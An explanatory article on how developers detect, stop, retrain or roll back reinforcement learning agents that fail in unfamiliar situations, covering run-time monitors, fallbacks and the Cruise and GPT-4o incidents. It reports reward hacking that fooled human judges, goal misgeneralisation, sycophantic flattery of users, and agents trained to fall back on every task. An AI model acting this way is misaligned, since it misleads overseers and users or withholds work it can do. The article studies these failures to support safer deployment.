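# How developers respond when a deployed reinforcement learning agent fails in unfamiliar situations

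## What it means for a deployed agent to fail outside its training distribution

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to act by trial and error. Developers supply a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions collect more of it. This way, developers don't have to specify the right action for every case. Agents trained at least partly this way play Go, control walking robots, do some of the driving in automated cars and, as language models, write and run code. An agent can do well in the situations it trained on and badly in others, which often arise only after deployment, when the agent is already working around people and property.

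Developers have three broad responses. They can stop the agent, for a few seconds or for months, and hand its job to a simpler system or a person. They can widen the range of simulated environments, retrain the agent and release a new version. Or they can let the agent keep learning in the real world, under safety constraints that limit the damage it does while it learns. The sensible response depends on why the agent failed, which is often hard to establish. Unfamiliar situations can cause several kinds of fault with different remedies, and some failures in deployment have nothing to do with novelty.

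### How an agent learns, and what happens at deployment

For example, a robot might carry parcels across a warehouse. At each moment the warehouse is in some state, which includes the robot's position, speed and load, and whether the floor is wet. The robot receives an observation of that state from its cameras and wheel sensors and picks an action, which is a command to its motors. The warehouse then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the reward function returns a number, such as plus one for a delivered parcel or minus five for a collision. This loop is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. If the observation leaves out part of the state, the process is partially observable.

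The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, such as one delivery. Later rewards often count for less in this total.

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts, and the early ones are clumsy, so developers run most of them in a simulator, a program that imitates the robot and its surroundings. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithms often need too much data, and are too unsafe, to learn in the real world without first training at length offline or in simulation. No simulator behaves exactly like the real system, and the difference is called the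 sim-to-real gap.

Developers can either freeze an agent's weights at deployment or let them keep changing. A strong argument for freezing them in high-stakes work is that each update may force developers to repeat an expensive audit. But the two options overlap. A frozen policy with a memory can still change its behaviour within an episode in response to what has just happened. And as Kirk and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps learning must already perform reasonably well when it is first deployed, or it would not be safe to use.

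### Why a good average says little about absent situations

The same survey describes the range of possible situations as a set of contexts. A context *c* fixes whatever stays constant during one episode: the layout of the warehouse, the state of the floor, the lighting, the weight of the parcel. The training distribution is the range of contexts the agent met in training, with how often it met each, written *p(c)*. What training tries to raise is an average over that distribution:

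*J*(π) = Σ *p*(*c*) · *R*(π, *c*), summed over all contexts *c*

Here π is the policy and *R*(π, *c*) is its expected return in context *c*. A context that never occurs in training has *p(c)* = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Two policies that behave the same way in every training context therefore get the same *J*, even if only one of them is safe on a wet floor, and *J* provides no basis for selecting the safe one. The policy developers get depends on how the network extrapolates.

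Suppose the invented warehouse robot was trained only on dry floors and now makes 10,000 trips a day, 50 of them across wet floors. It fails on 0.1% of dry trips and 20% of wet ones, which comes to about 10 failures a day on each, so 0.5% of the trips cause about half the failures. A manager who watches only the average sees a success rate of 99.8%, compared with 99.9% on dry floors alone, although a wet trip is 200 times as likely to fail as a dry one. If a leaking roof raises the number of wet trips to 500 a day, the same robot will fail about 110 times a day.

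A situation is out of distribution when it is absent from the training distribution, or so rare in it that the agent had little chance to learn how to handle it. A situation can be new to the agent without being out of distribution. Every real warehouse differs a little from every simulated one, and agents can fail even in new situations drawn from the distribution they trained on. The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) trained agents on a limited number of small grid maps containing lava, then tested them on unseen maps of the same sort. Some agents that performed perfectly in training walked into the lava on the new maps.

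Agents fail outside their training distribution partly because training can favour a fragile strategy over a robust one. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. In a new zoo, it may read the map correctly less than 95% of the time, which would make peeking the better strategy. The researchers also built a game in which an agent must name the item in a picture. It can guess as many times as it needs but loses a point for each wrong guess. The trained agent had never needed a second guess in training, and on unfamiliar pictures it either got the label at once or repeated the same wrong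 label at every step. A variant that worked down its list of candidate labels performed identically in training but did better on new pictures.

How much an agent's performance drops also depends on what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can differ between training and deployment: the state in which an episode starts, how the state produces an observation, how the hardware and software execute the policy, how the world responds to actions, and the reward. The paper then regroups published benchmark results by these categories. One method for controlling a simulated robot hand succeeded about 90% of the time in its training scene, 61% of the time under a mild change of camera angle, and never when the colours changed. Another method's success rate fell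 from 86% to 60% under the harder colour change, but to 16% under the harder camera change.

The contrast was starkest in simulated driving, where a policy that had scored about 90 on its training highways scored 98 in mildly altered weather, 22 in the hardest weather setting, and 3.3 on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. A developer who had tested only the mild weather would have called this policy robust. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training scores from published graphs, so the percentage losses are approximate, but errors in reading the graphs could not explain a drop from 90 to 3.

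### Lost competence, a wrong goal, a wrong reward

An agent may lose the ability to do its job in a new situation. For example, a warehouse robot might brake on a wet floor as if it were dry and slide into a shelf. This is lost competence, which researchers call capability misgeneralisation.

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. In another, an agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze, but its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. Offered a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, after excluding runs where the red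 line blocked the way.

A single agent can both lose its skill in one unfamiliar situation and skilfully pursue the wrong goal in another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept incurring penalties, even though its inputs included its recent reward. It scored much worse than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. This is why AI safety researchers worry more about goal misgeneralisation than about loss of skill.

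Definitions of goal misgeneralisation do not assume that a neural network wants anything when they attribute a "goal" to an agent. For Shah and colleagues, the term means that the model does not carry out the intended task in the new setting, though it could after a little tuning, and that its behaviour there fits some other task well. Langosco and colleagues require the agent's path to be more likely under a model of something that optimises a reward than under a model of an unoptimised device.

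Both kinds of failure can occur when the reward correctly describes what the developers wanted, but sometimes the reward itself is wrong. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from the designer's actual preferences, and they call exploiting that departure reward hacking. They cite a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball, with human judges supplying the feedback. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the judges rewarded it. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose reward counts deliveries per hour and ignores broken parcels would throw parcels around even on dry floors.

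The definitions suggest a rough test, which is to compute the reward that the training system would have given the failed episode. If the robot scores highly while doing harm, the reward was wrong. If it scores low, the reward at least reflected the failure, and developers still have to determine whether the robot was floundering or doing something else well.

The test is less clear-cut when the reward is a learned model or a human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem in language models, uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between the true objective and the reward used in training. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. As optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs, the reward can stop tracking their quality. So a flaw in the reward may also first become visible in unfamiliar situations.

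### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

If the robot has lost competence on wet floors, simulated wet floors are the obvious cure, provided somebody thinks of them.

More training environments reduce goal misgeneralisation only if the intended goal and the unintended one lead to different behaviour in them. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present during those steps, so collecting shields was useful. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this almost completely. Adding more 25-step episodes with new monsters in new places would have done little to distinguish the two goals, however many were added.

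The wrong kind of variety in training may make failures worse. Langosco and colleagues list a sufficiently diverse training environment as one of the preconditions for goal misgeneralisation, because without it the agent never acquires skills that work in new environments. Ngo and colleagues make a related point about agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions with a learned world model and ranking those results with a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, a better world model makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

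Training an agent in more environments does not fix a misspecified reward if the same formula scores all of them, and better training can make the results worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with deliberately faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing network size and training time. The more capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. The researchers varied the agents and not the range of environments, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of adding environments. New environments could still expose the flaw to a developer who looks at the behaviour as well as the score, but the developer would have to change the reward to fix it.

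The cause of a failure can remain unclear even when the training procedure is documented. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the model had seen few harmful questions during tuning and had learned to be informative regardless of harm. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded this kind of reply. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues considered the case unclear.

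### Cases that fit badly

Some situations appear in the training data, but only rarely. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut does not count a problem as misgeneralisation if it already existed in training and went unnoticed because it was rare. The definition of "out of distribution" given above has to be looser, because an agent that met three wet floors in a million simulated trips is hardly better off than one that met none. There is no natural cut-off for how rare a situation must be to count as out of distribution, partly because the training method matters as well as the number of examples. The experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from a false one. In a maze game, a share of 1% was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal when the training system picked levels on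 which the agent fell far short of the best possible score. With random sampling, agents still learned the wrong goal at shares where this method succeeded.

Ordinary software faults can look like failures of learning. If a firmware update reports wheel speed in the wrong units, the robot will drive badly even in a familiar warehouse. Wibowo and colleagues count a change in numerical precision or hardware that alters the policy's choice of actions as one kind of shift, and corrupted sensor readings as another. This classification is defensible, but the developers should repair the faulty update rather than retrain the robot.

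Sensors cannot tell some situations apart. If a wet floor and a dry one produce the same camera image and wheel readings, a memoryless policy cannot treat them differently, however much it is trained. The agent can drive slowly everywhere, or its owners can buy a better sensor. A policy with memory might notice the first skid. Ghosh and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the observation contains the answer but the agent has seen too few examples to extract it, as with the zookeeper and its map. Training in more contexts does help with that problem.

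Monitoring can also miss hidden changes at first. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the scene correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and its camera shows a mirror image. In both periods, the agent appears to be on the left in 70% of its first observations. Software that checks for unfamiliar observations therefore cannot detect the change until the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

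An agent can also create its own unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn continuously in a small world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where a cleared forest could not regrow, the agent still cut down the last tree, and nothing it learned later could restore the forest.

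An agent cannot resolve some ambiguities from its training data. Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot that trained on a clear worktop and now finds a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be bad, harmless or even desired, and the robot's experience is compatible with all three. Developers can add vases to the simulator, but the robot will face the same ambiguity with the next unfamiliar object.

### Which systems count

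In many legged robots and robot hands, a policy trained in simulation issues the movement commands directly, so a fall can often count as a failure of that policy, although a worn motor can also cause one. In an automated car, reinforcement learning may have shaped the choice of manoeuvre while other methods trained the software that recognises pedestrians. A crash that began with a missed pedestrian is then a failure of a learned system, but not of one trained by reinforcement learning. Go programs have fixed rules and a perfect view of the board, so anything unfamiliar comes from the opponent.

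Failures outside the training distribution are hardest to identify in language-model agents. Developers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of text, then apply reinforcement learning with rewards from human ratings, other models or programs that check the answer. A failure may stem from either stage. Developers have not published the training data for most of these models, so outsiders usually cannot establish whether a situation was absent from training and have to infer it from how uncertain the model appears.

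## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and stopping on the spot

Stopping a policy, unlike retraining it properly, does not require any idea of why it failed, so developers can automate the decision to stop before anyone has diagnosed the problem. They do this with a run-time monitor, software that checks the agent's situation as it works and hands control to a fallback when something looks wrong. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a human, or a routine that halts the system. The policy cannot be relied on to signal a problem, because an ordinary policy network outputs an action for any observation, however little that observation resembles its training data.

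### From a score to a switch

Many times a second, the monitor computes a score for how unfamiliar or dangerous the situation is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor switches to the fallback.

One way to compute the score is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same job from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same outputs on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their outputs can serve as the score. Suppose five networks in the warehouse robot predict stopping distances of 1.0 to 1.1 metres on a dry floor and 0.9 to 2.5 metres on a wet one. The wider spread on the wet floor is a good reason to stop. The method fails if all five networks make similar wrong predictions, because the spread is then small.

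Another option is to train a network to compress and rebuild the robot's camera images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error can be the score. A third option is to train a network on past failures to estimate the chance of a collision in the next few seconds. This network can learn to ignore harmless novelty, such as a new poster on the wall. But training it requires examples of failures, and its estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where they matter most.

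Developers don't know which unfamiliar situations the agent will meet, so they can't use those to tune the threshold. They can run the agent in familiar situations, record the scores, and pick a threshold that 99% of the scores stay below. But a robot checks its score many times on each trip. With 100 independent checks per trip, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would stop 63% of ordinary trips. To stop only 2% of them, the rate per check would have to be about 0.02%. Successive scores tend to be similar, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the risk of false alarms is still one reason to average the score over time before acting on it.

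In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) built a monitor of this kind for a version of the video game Breakout. They trained the policy on a black background. They also trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a third network with fixed random weights. The second network could do this well only for game states like those it had trained on, so they used its error as the unfamiliarity score. When they changed the background from black to a very dark grey, the running average of the score left its normal range, and after 50 time steps the monitor would have switched the policy off. They defined all unfamiliar states as unsafe, so the example does not show that the policy had begun to play badly.

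Earlier experiments had tested whether monitors actually prevent catastrophes, with mixed results. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton et al., 2019) tested two methods on small grid maps like the lava maps described earlier. One averaged the outputs of an ensemble, and the other used a blocking classifier, a network that learns to recognise catastrophic actions and blocks them. Both significantly reduced catastrophes on unseen maps, but similar methods made no significant difference in the more complex CoinRun. The ensemble's uncertainty in CoinRun did help to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps, so it could be used to call for human help. This benefit is more modest, because a few steps of a video game may last less than a second and a person needs time to see what is going on.

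Blocking classifiers had worked better in earlier research. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human watched an agent learn the video game Pong and blocked its catastrophic actions, and a classifier learned from the human's decisions to block them too. The classifier then blocked every catastrophe when applied to several other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes. But all these agents were playing Pong, so the classifier was not tested in unfamiliar surroundings, which a deployed robot's monitor has to handle.

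### What false alarms cost

When unfamiliar situations are rare, even an accurate detector mostly stops the agent in familiar ones. Suppose the warehouse robot, which crosses wet floors on 50 of its 10,000 daily trips, gets a detector that stops 90% of the wet trips and 2% of the dry ones. Each day the detector stops 45 wet trips and 199 dry ones. At the earlier failure rates of 20% on wet floors and 0.1% on dry ones, those wet trips would have produced 9 failures and the dry ones about 0.2, so almost all of the benefit comes from fewer than a fifth of the stops.

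Stopping can also cause failures. For example, a forklift might hit a robot that has halted in an aisle. If such accidents are about as bad as the ones the detector prevents, the 244 stops do net harm once more than 9 of them (about 3.7%) cause an accident. The threshold is 9 because 45 of the stops are genuine, and the agent would otherwise fail in 20% of those cases.

The table compares this detector with a more lenient setting and with a day when a leaking roof wets the floor for 500 trips.

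| Detector and conditions | Wet trips stopped | Dry trips stopped | Wet-floor failures averted | Break-even rate of harm per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, misfires on 2%; 50 wet trips | 45 | 199 | 9 | 3.7% |
| Catches 60%, misfires on 0.2%; 50 wet trips | 30 | 20 | 6 | 12% |
| Catches 90%, misfires on 2%; 500 wet trips | 450 | 190 | 90 | 14% |

On an ordinary day, the stricter setting prevents three more failures than the lenient one but causes 194 more stops. It is the better choice only if fewer than about 1.5% of stops cause an accident. So developers can't choose a threshold by looking at the detector alone. They also need to know how dangerous it is to stop and how often the unfamiliar situation occurs, a rate that can change overnight.

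### Whether the alarm comes in time

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that every correct alarm prevents the failure. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this assumption on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They trained its policy by reinforcement learning until it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, then froze the weights. They then altered the task in five ways: doubling the box's dimensions, making the box 20 times as heavy, replacing it with a sphere, placing it near the edge of the table, or making it slide at a constant speed.

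They ran 100 episodes with each alteration. The policy succeeded in 89 episodes when the box was near the edge, but in only 14 when it was oversized. They counted an episode as dangerous if the object fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table. This happened in 198 of the 500 altered episodes and in none of the 100 unaltered ones. Unlike in most real accidents, there is little doubt that unfamiliarity was the cause, because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

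They then compared three detectors. The simplest measured how far each state was from the nearest state in a stored set of training episodes. The other two had learned to predict what would happen next, and used their prediction errors as scores. One predicted several steps ahead from the sequence of past states, and the other predicted the next state from the current state and action.

All three detectors did well on a common machine-learning measure, the probability that a randomly chosen moment from an altered episode gets a higher score than one from an ordinary episode. This probability averaged about 0.9 for each detector, where 0.5 would be chance.

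But a high score is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Haider and colleagues replayed each dangerous episode, freezing the arm one time step earlier on each attempt until this prevented the drop. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the alteration. In 47 of the 198 dangerous episodes, freezing the arm never prevented the drop. Of these, 41 involved the sliding box, which presumably slid off the table on its own.

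With thresholds set so that 99% of ordinary scores stayed below them, the best detector raised the alarm in time in 65% of dangerous episodes, averaged over the five alterations, and the worst did so in 52%. The heavy box was the hardest alteration to detect in time. The detectors received only positions and movements, so a heavy box looked just like a light one until the arm tried to lift it. The detector that predicted the effect of each action raised the alarm in time in 43% of these episodes, compared with 10% and 13% for the others.

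The alarms were also poor at separating dangerous episodes from harmless ones. The published rates for the best detector imply that it would have prevented about 122 of the 198 dangerous drops, but would also have interrupted about 227 of the 302 harmless episodes. These alarms were in a sense correct, because the objects really were unfamiliar, but the policy often coped anyway. Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is very sensitive but not very specific, and that it is useless without a fallback that can keep the system safe.

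The experiment covers one simulated task and five alterations that the researchers chose. Every episode in the final comparison was altered, so the results don't show how often the detectors would interrupt ordinary work. Still, the results are a strong reason to distrust a detector that developers have tested only on its ability to recognise novelty.

Detectors based on prediction error also seem poorly suited to detecting goal misgeneralisation. When the agent kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, its actions still had their usual effects, so a detector that predicted those effects would probably have raised no alarm.

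### When stopping is not safe

A fallback is meant to bring the system to a safe state, one where it can remain without causing harm. Such a state may be easy to reach, hard to reach or nonexistent. A robot arm holding a box can often freeze safely, but a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. Whether a car can stop safely depends on the traffic, the road and whether anyone is under the car.

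On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the taxi's software then wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. It made the car pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise said this manoeuvre dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

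Pulling over is often a sensible fallback after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But in this case, pulling over caused harm. Cruise, which had already halted its driverless operations, recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the updated software would keep the cars stationary in similar cases.

The recall report attributes the manoeuvre to the collision-detection software. The case shows that a fallback needs its own assessment of the situation, because a monitor that correctly classified the collision as abnormal would have made no difference if it had then triggered the same pull-over. It does not show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning failed, or that the software misclassified the collision because it was unfamiliar.

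Stopping can also cause trouble. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that it had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but that they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision. So many lights were dark at once that a surge of requests delayed the replies. In its explanation, Waymo did not attribute the halts to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

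The warehouse arithmetic leaves out this kind of overload because it treats stops as separate events. Suppose a person needs three minutes to check each stopped robot. Spread over a day, 244 stops take about 12 hours of work, which two people on successive shifts could manage. But if a sprinkler goes off and 200 robots stop within a minute, one person will need 10 hours to clear them, and the stopped robots will block the aisles for the others in the meantime. An unfamiliar event often affects many agents at once, so the people who check stopped agents are likely to be busiest when they are most needed.

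Handing over control is easier and less risky in industrial cooling than in driving. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed a reinforcement learning system for cooling equipment that could return control to conventional controllers. These were designed to do the whole job by themselves, so switching to them was a much better fallback than stopping a car in a junction. Temperatures in a large building also change slowly, which leaves time for the handover. A needless switch may waste some electricity but rarely endangers anyone, so the developers can set a strict threshold and accept many false alarms. The arrangement would still be vulnerable to a fault that affects both the learned system and the conventional controllers, such as a broken temperature sensor that they share.

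### Fallbacks with guarantees

If developers can prove that a fallback works, they may be able to extend the proof to a system that uses a learned policy most of the time. The Simplex architecture, an established approach, lets an unverified controller run until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, then switches to a certified backup. The guarantee holds only if the monitor switches early enough.

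Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, take a different approach that needs no model of how the system behaves. Their CALF-Wrapper combines a learned policy with a fallback that provably brings the system to a goal region and keeps it there. It chooses between them using the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates the future reward the policy will collect from the current state.

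The wrapper keeps a record of the best critic estimate so far, *v*_best. At each time step it applies this rule:

1. If the system is already in the goal region, use the fallback.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate is at least *v*_best + *ν*, where *ν* is a fixed minimum improvement, use the learned policy and update the record.
3. If there is no such improvement, use the learned policy anyway with a probability that shrinks over time, and use the fallback the rest of the time.

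The guarantee holds because the learned policy can take control only a finite number of times. If the critic's estimate starts at −100, can never exceed 0, and must improve by at least 0.5 each time, the second step can select the learned policy at most 200 times. The probabilities in the third step must shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. In one setting that Malaniya and colleagues tested, the probability starts at 1 and falls by 1% per step, so the expected number of selections is about 100 even over unlimited time. Eventually, the fallback takes permanent control and brings the system to the goal. If the fallback reaches the goal with a probability of at least 95%, so does the combination.

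This argument holds even if the critic is inaccurate. A bad critic can waste time and reward, but it can't keep the learned policy in control forever if the critic's estimates have an upper limit, which developers can add by capping them.

The assumptions about the fallback are much more demanding. It has to work from every possible state, including any state in which the learned policy might leave the system, and under the conditions that exist at deployment. If engineers have proved that the warehouse robot's fallback reaches its charging station on dry floors, the proof does not cover wet ones. The basic guarantee also sets no time limit for reaching the goal. Malaniya and colleagues derive bounds on the time needed, but only under further assumptions, including one about how fast the fallback approaches the goal. CALF-Wrapper also does not prevent the system from breaking safety limits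 along the way, so the guarantee could still hold if the robot hit a shelf before reaching its charging station.

The researchers tested the wrapper on four simulated control tasks, with 100 trials for each configuration. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The best-trained learned policy succeeded in 77% of trials and the fallback in all of them. When set to rely mostly on the fallback, the wrapper also succeeded in every trial and earned a better average return (−203) than the learned policy (−341) or the fallback (−373).

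The lack of a deadline mattered in another task, in which a mobile robot could collect treasure before going to its goal. The fallback always reached the goal, but when the learned policy had control for most of the episode, the robot ended at the goal in only 6% of trials. It still earned a high return because it collected the treasure. The theorem still held, since the robot would have reached the goal eventually, but each episode ended after 1,000 steps.

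Results were also worse with poorly trained policies. The wrapper earned significantly less reward than the fallback alone in 15 of 24 comparisons, and significantly more in only one. In an underwater vehicle task, the fallback averaged −660, while even the wrapper's most cautious setting averaged −1,148, although both always reached the goal. The tests with poorly trained policies are the closest the experiments come to deployment in an unfamiliar situation, where a once-good policy has become bad. The researchers tested the wrapper with a noisy critic, but they did not change the tasks after training.

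### Teaching an agent to stop

Developers can also train the agent to decide when to stop by rewarding it for stopping. In principle, this is easy. If the warehouse robot keeps its earlier rewards (+1 for a delivery, −5 for a collision) and all its failures are collisions, its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on a wet trip and 0.994 on a dry one. Setting the reward for stopping anywhere between these two values should lead the robot to stop on wet floors and drive on dry ones, if it can tell them apart.

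But the robot has to learn to drive at the same time. Early in training, it might crash on half of its dry trips as well, for an expected reward of −2. If stopping earns 0, stopping is better everywhere, and the robot may learn to stop on every trip. It then no longer gets the practice that would have made driving worthwhile.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found this effect in experiments. In the simplest, a small neural network had to find its way through mazes. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time, and a fixed amount *c* for going to an easily reached safe square. Every maze had a solution, so an ideal agent would never need the safe square. With *c* = 0.1, the network almost stopped using the safe square and made many errors. With *c* = 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate,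 it solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. With every tested value of 0.3 or more, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time.

Ordinary training adjusts the network to raise its expected reward, *p*_S + *c* · *p*_F, where *p*_S and *p*_F are the probabilities of success and fallback, and *c* is the reward for falling back. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − *p*_F as *p*_F approaches 1. A network that falls back 99.9% of the time therefore gets stuck, because training barely changes it even if success would bring a far higher reward.

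Their alternative, GracefulRL, tries to raise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) · log *p*_S + *c* · log(1 − *p*_E)

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. If the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected reward rises by only 0.001, but log *p*_S rises by 0.69, as much as if success had risen from 20% to 40%. The training signal therefore stays strong even when the network almost always falls back. The proof needs some technical conditions and describes the average update, whereas real training estimates the update from a limited number of attempts. With *c* = 0.8, maze networks trained on only 16 or 32 attempts per update still ended up always falling back, while those trained on 64 did not.

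The researchers also applied the method to language models, where falling back could mean answering "I don't know". They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. When prompted to attempt every question, it got 79.1% of its answers wrong. In its most cautious setting, it answered 8.9% of the questions wrongly, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. It avoided most of the errors by declining to answer, which, based on these figures, it did at least 73% of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

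A reward for stopping can even help an agent succeed. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares and loses on hitting a mine. Arora and colleagues treated an unfinished board with no mines uncovered as a fallback. A model that got no reward for this outcome solved 67.4% of test puzzles and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with GracefulRL and a fallback reward of 0.5 solved 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained with the same reward and an ordinary method always fell back and solved none. The model without a fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when it had nothing to lose by guessing.

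A simpler remedy is to adjust the reward for falling back during training so that the reward always stays below the agent's current success rate. Arora and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, but the models eventually stopped falling back. The larger model declined to answer about 30% of the time at first, but below 0.5% of the time after about 850 training steps.

There is some evidence that learned stopping carries over to unfamiliar subjects. The researchers tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, a set of questions in fields such as history and medicine, many of which have no reliable answer. They used a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model declines to answer most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. The score rose from 0.472 in one of the model's less cautious settings to 0.677 in the most cautious, compared with 0.590 for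 a standard model of the same size. The transfer was still far from perfect, and the decision to stop depends on the same network that may be unable to handle the question.

Arora and colleagues lacked the computing power to test coding agents or long tasks. In such tasks, the fallback may require skill. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem can decline to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it corrupted unless it first undoes its changes.

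## Taking the agent out of service and deciding when it returns

An agent that stops safely usually starts again soon. If nothing else changes, it will treat the next wet floor the same way as the last one. After a serious or repeated failure, developers therefore have to decide whether the agent should keep working, where, and in which version. They normally decide for the whole fleet, because robots or cars running the same software share its faults.

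### Withdrawal, restriction and rollback

Full withdrawal means the agent stops doing its job everywhere until further notice. As with an emergency stop, developers don't need to diagnose the failure first, but they must be able to reach every copy of the agent, and someone else has to do its work or it goes undone. A withdrawal can last much longer than planned. In October 2023, after the accident in San Francisco described earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and Cruise halted its driverless service in every city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the service had resumed.

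Developers can instead keep the agent working but restrict its operating domain to certain places, conditions or tasks. This limits the agent's work to situations its training distribution already covers, whereas retraining expands that distribution. The restriction helps only if someone can enforce it without relying on the ability that failed. A warehouse robot that can't recognise wet floors can't obey an instruction to avoid them. Its owners could keep it out of the loading bay whenever rain is forecast, though this would also prevent many trips across dry floors.

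Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version of the agent. It works only if the developers kept a copy that still runs on the current hardware and software and doesn't have the fault. Rollback therefore suits failures that an update introduced. If no version of a robot's agent could handle wet floors, reinstalling an old one won't help, and it will bring back any faults that the newer version had fixed.

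In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI had finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

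*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes an update in which OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The established cause was therefore a faulty reward rather than unfamiliar situations. Rollback still worked, because OpenAI had trained the previous version without the new mixture of rewards. The episode also shows that tests can miss such a fault, since the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

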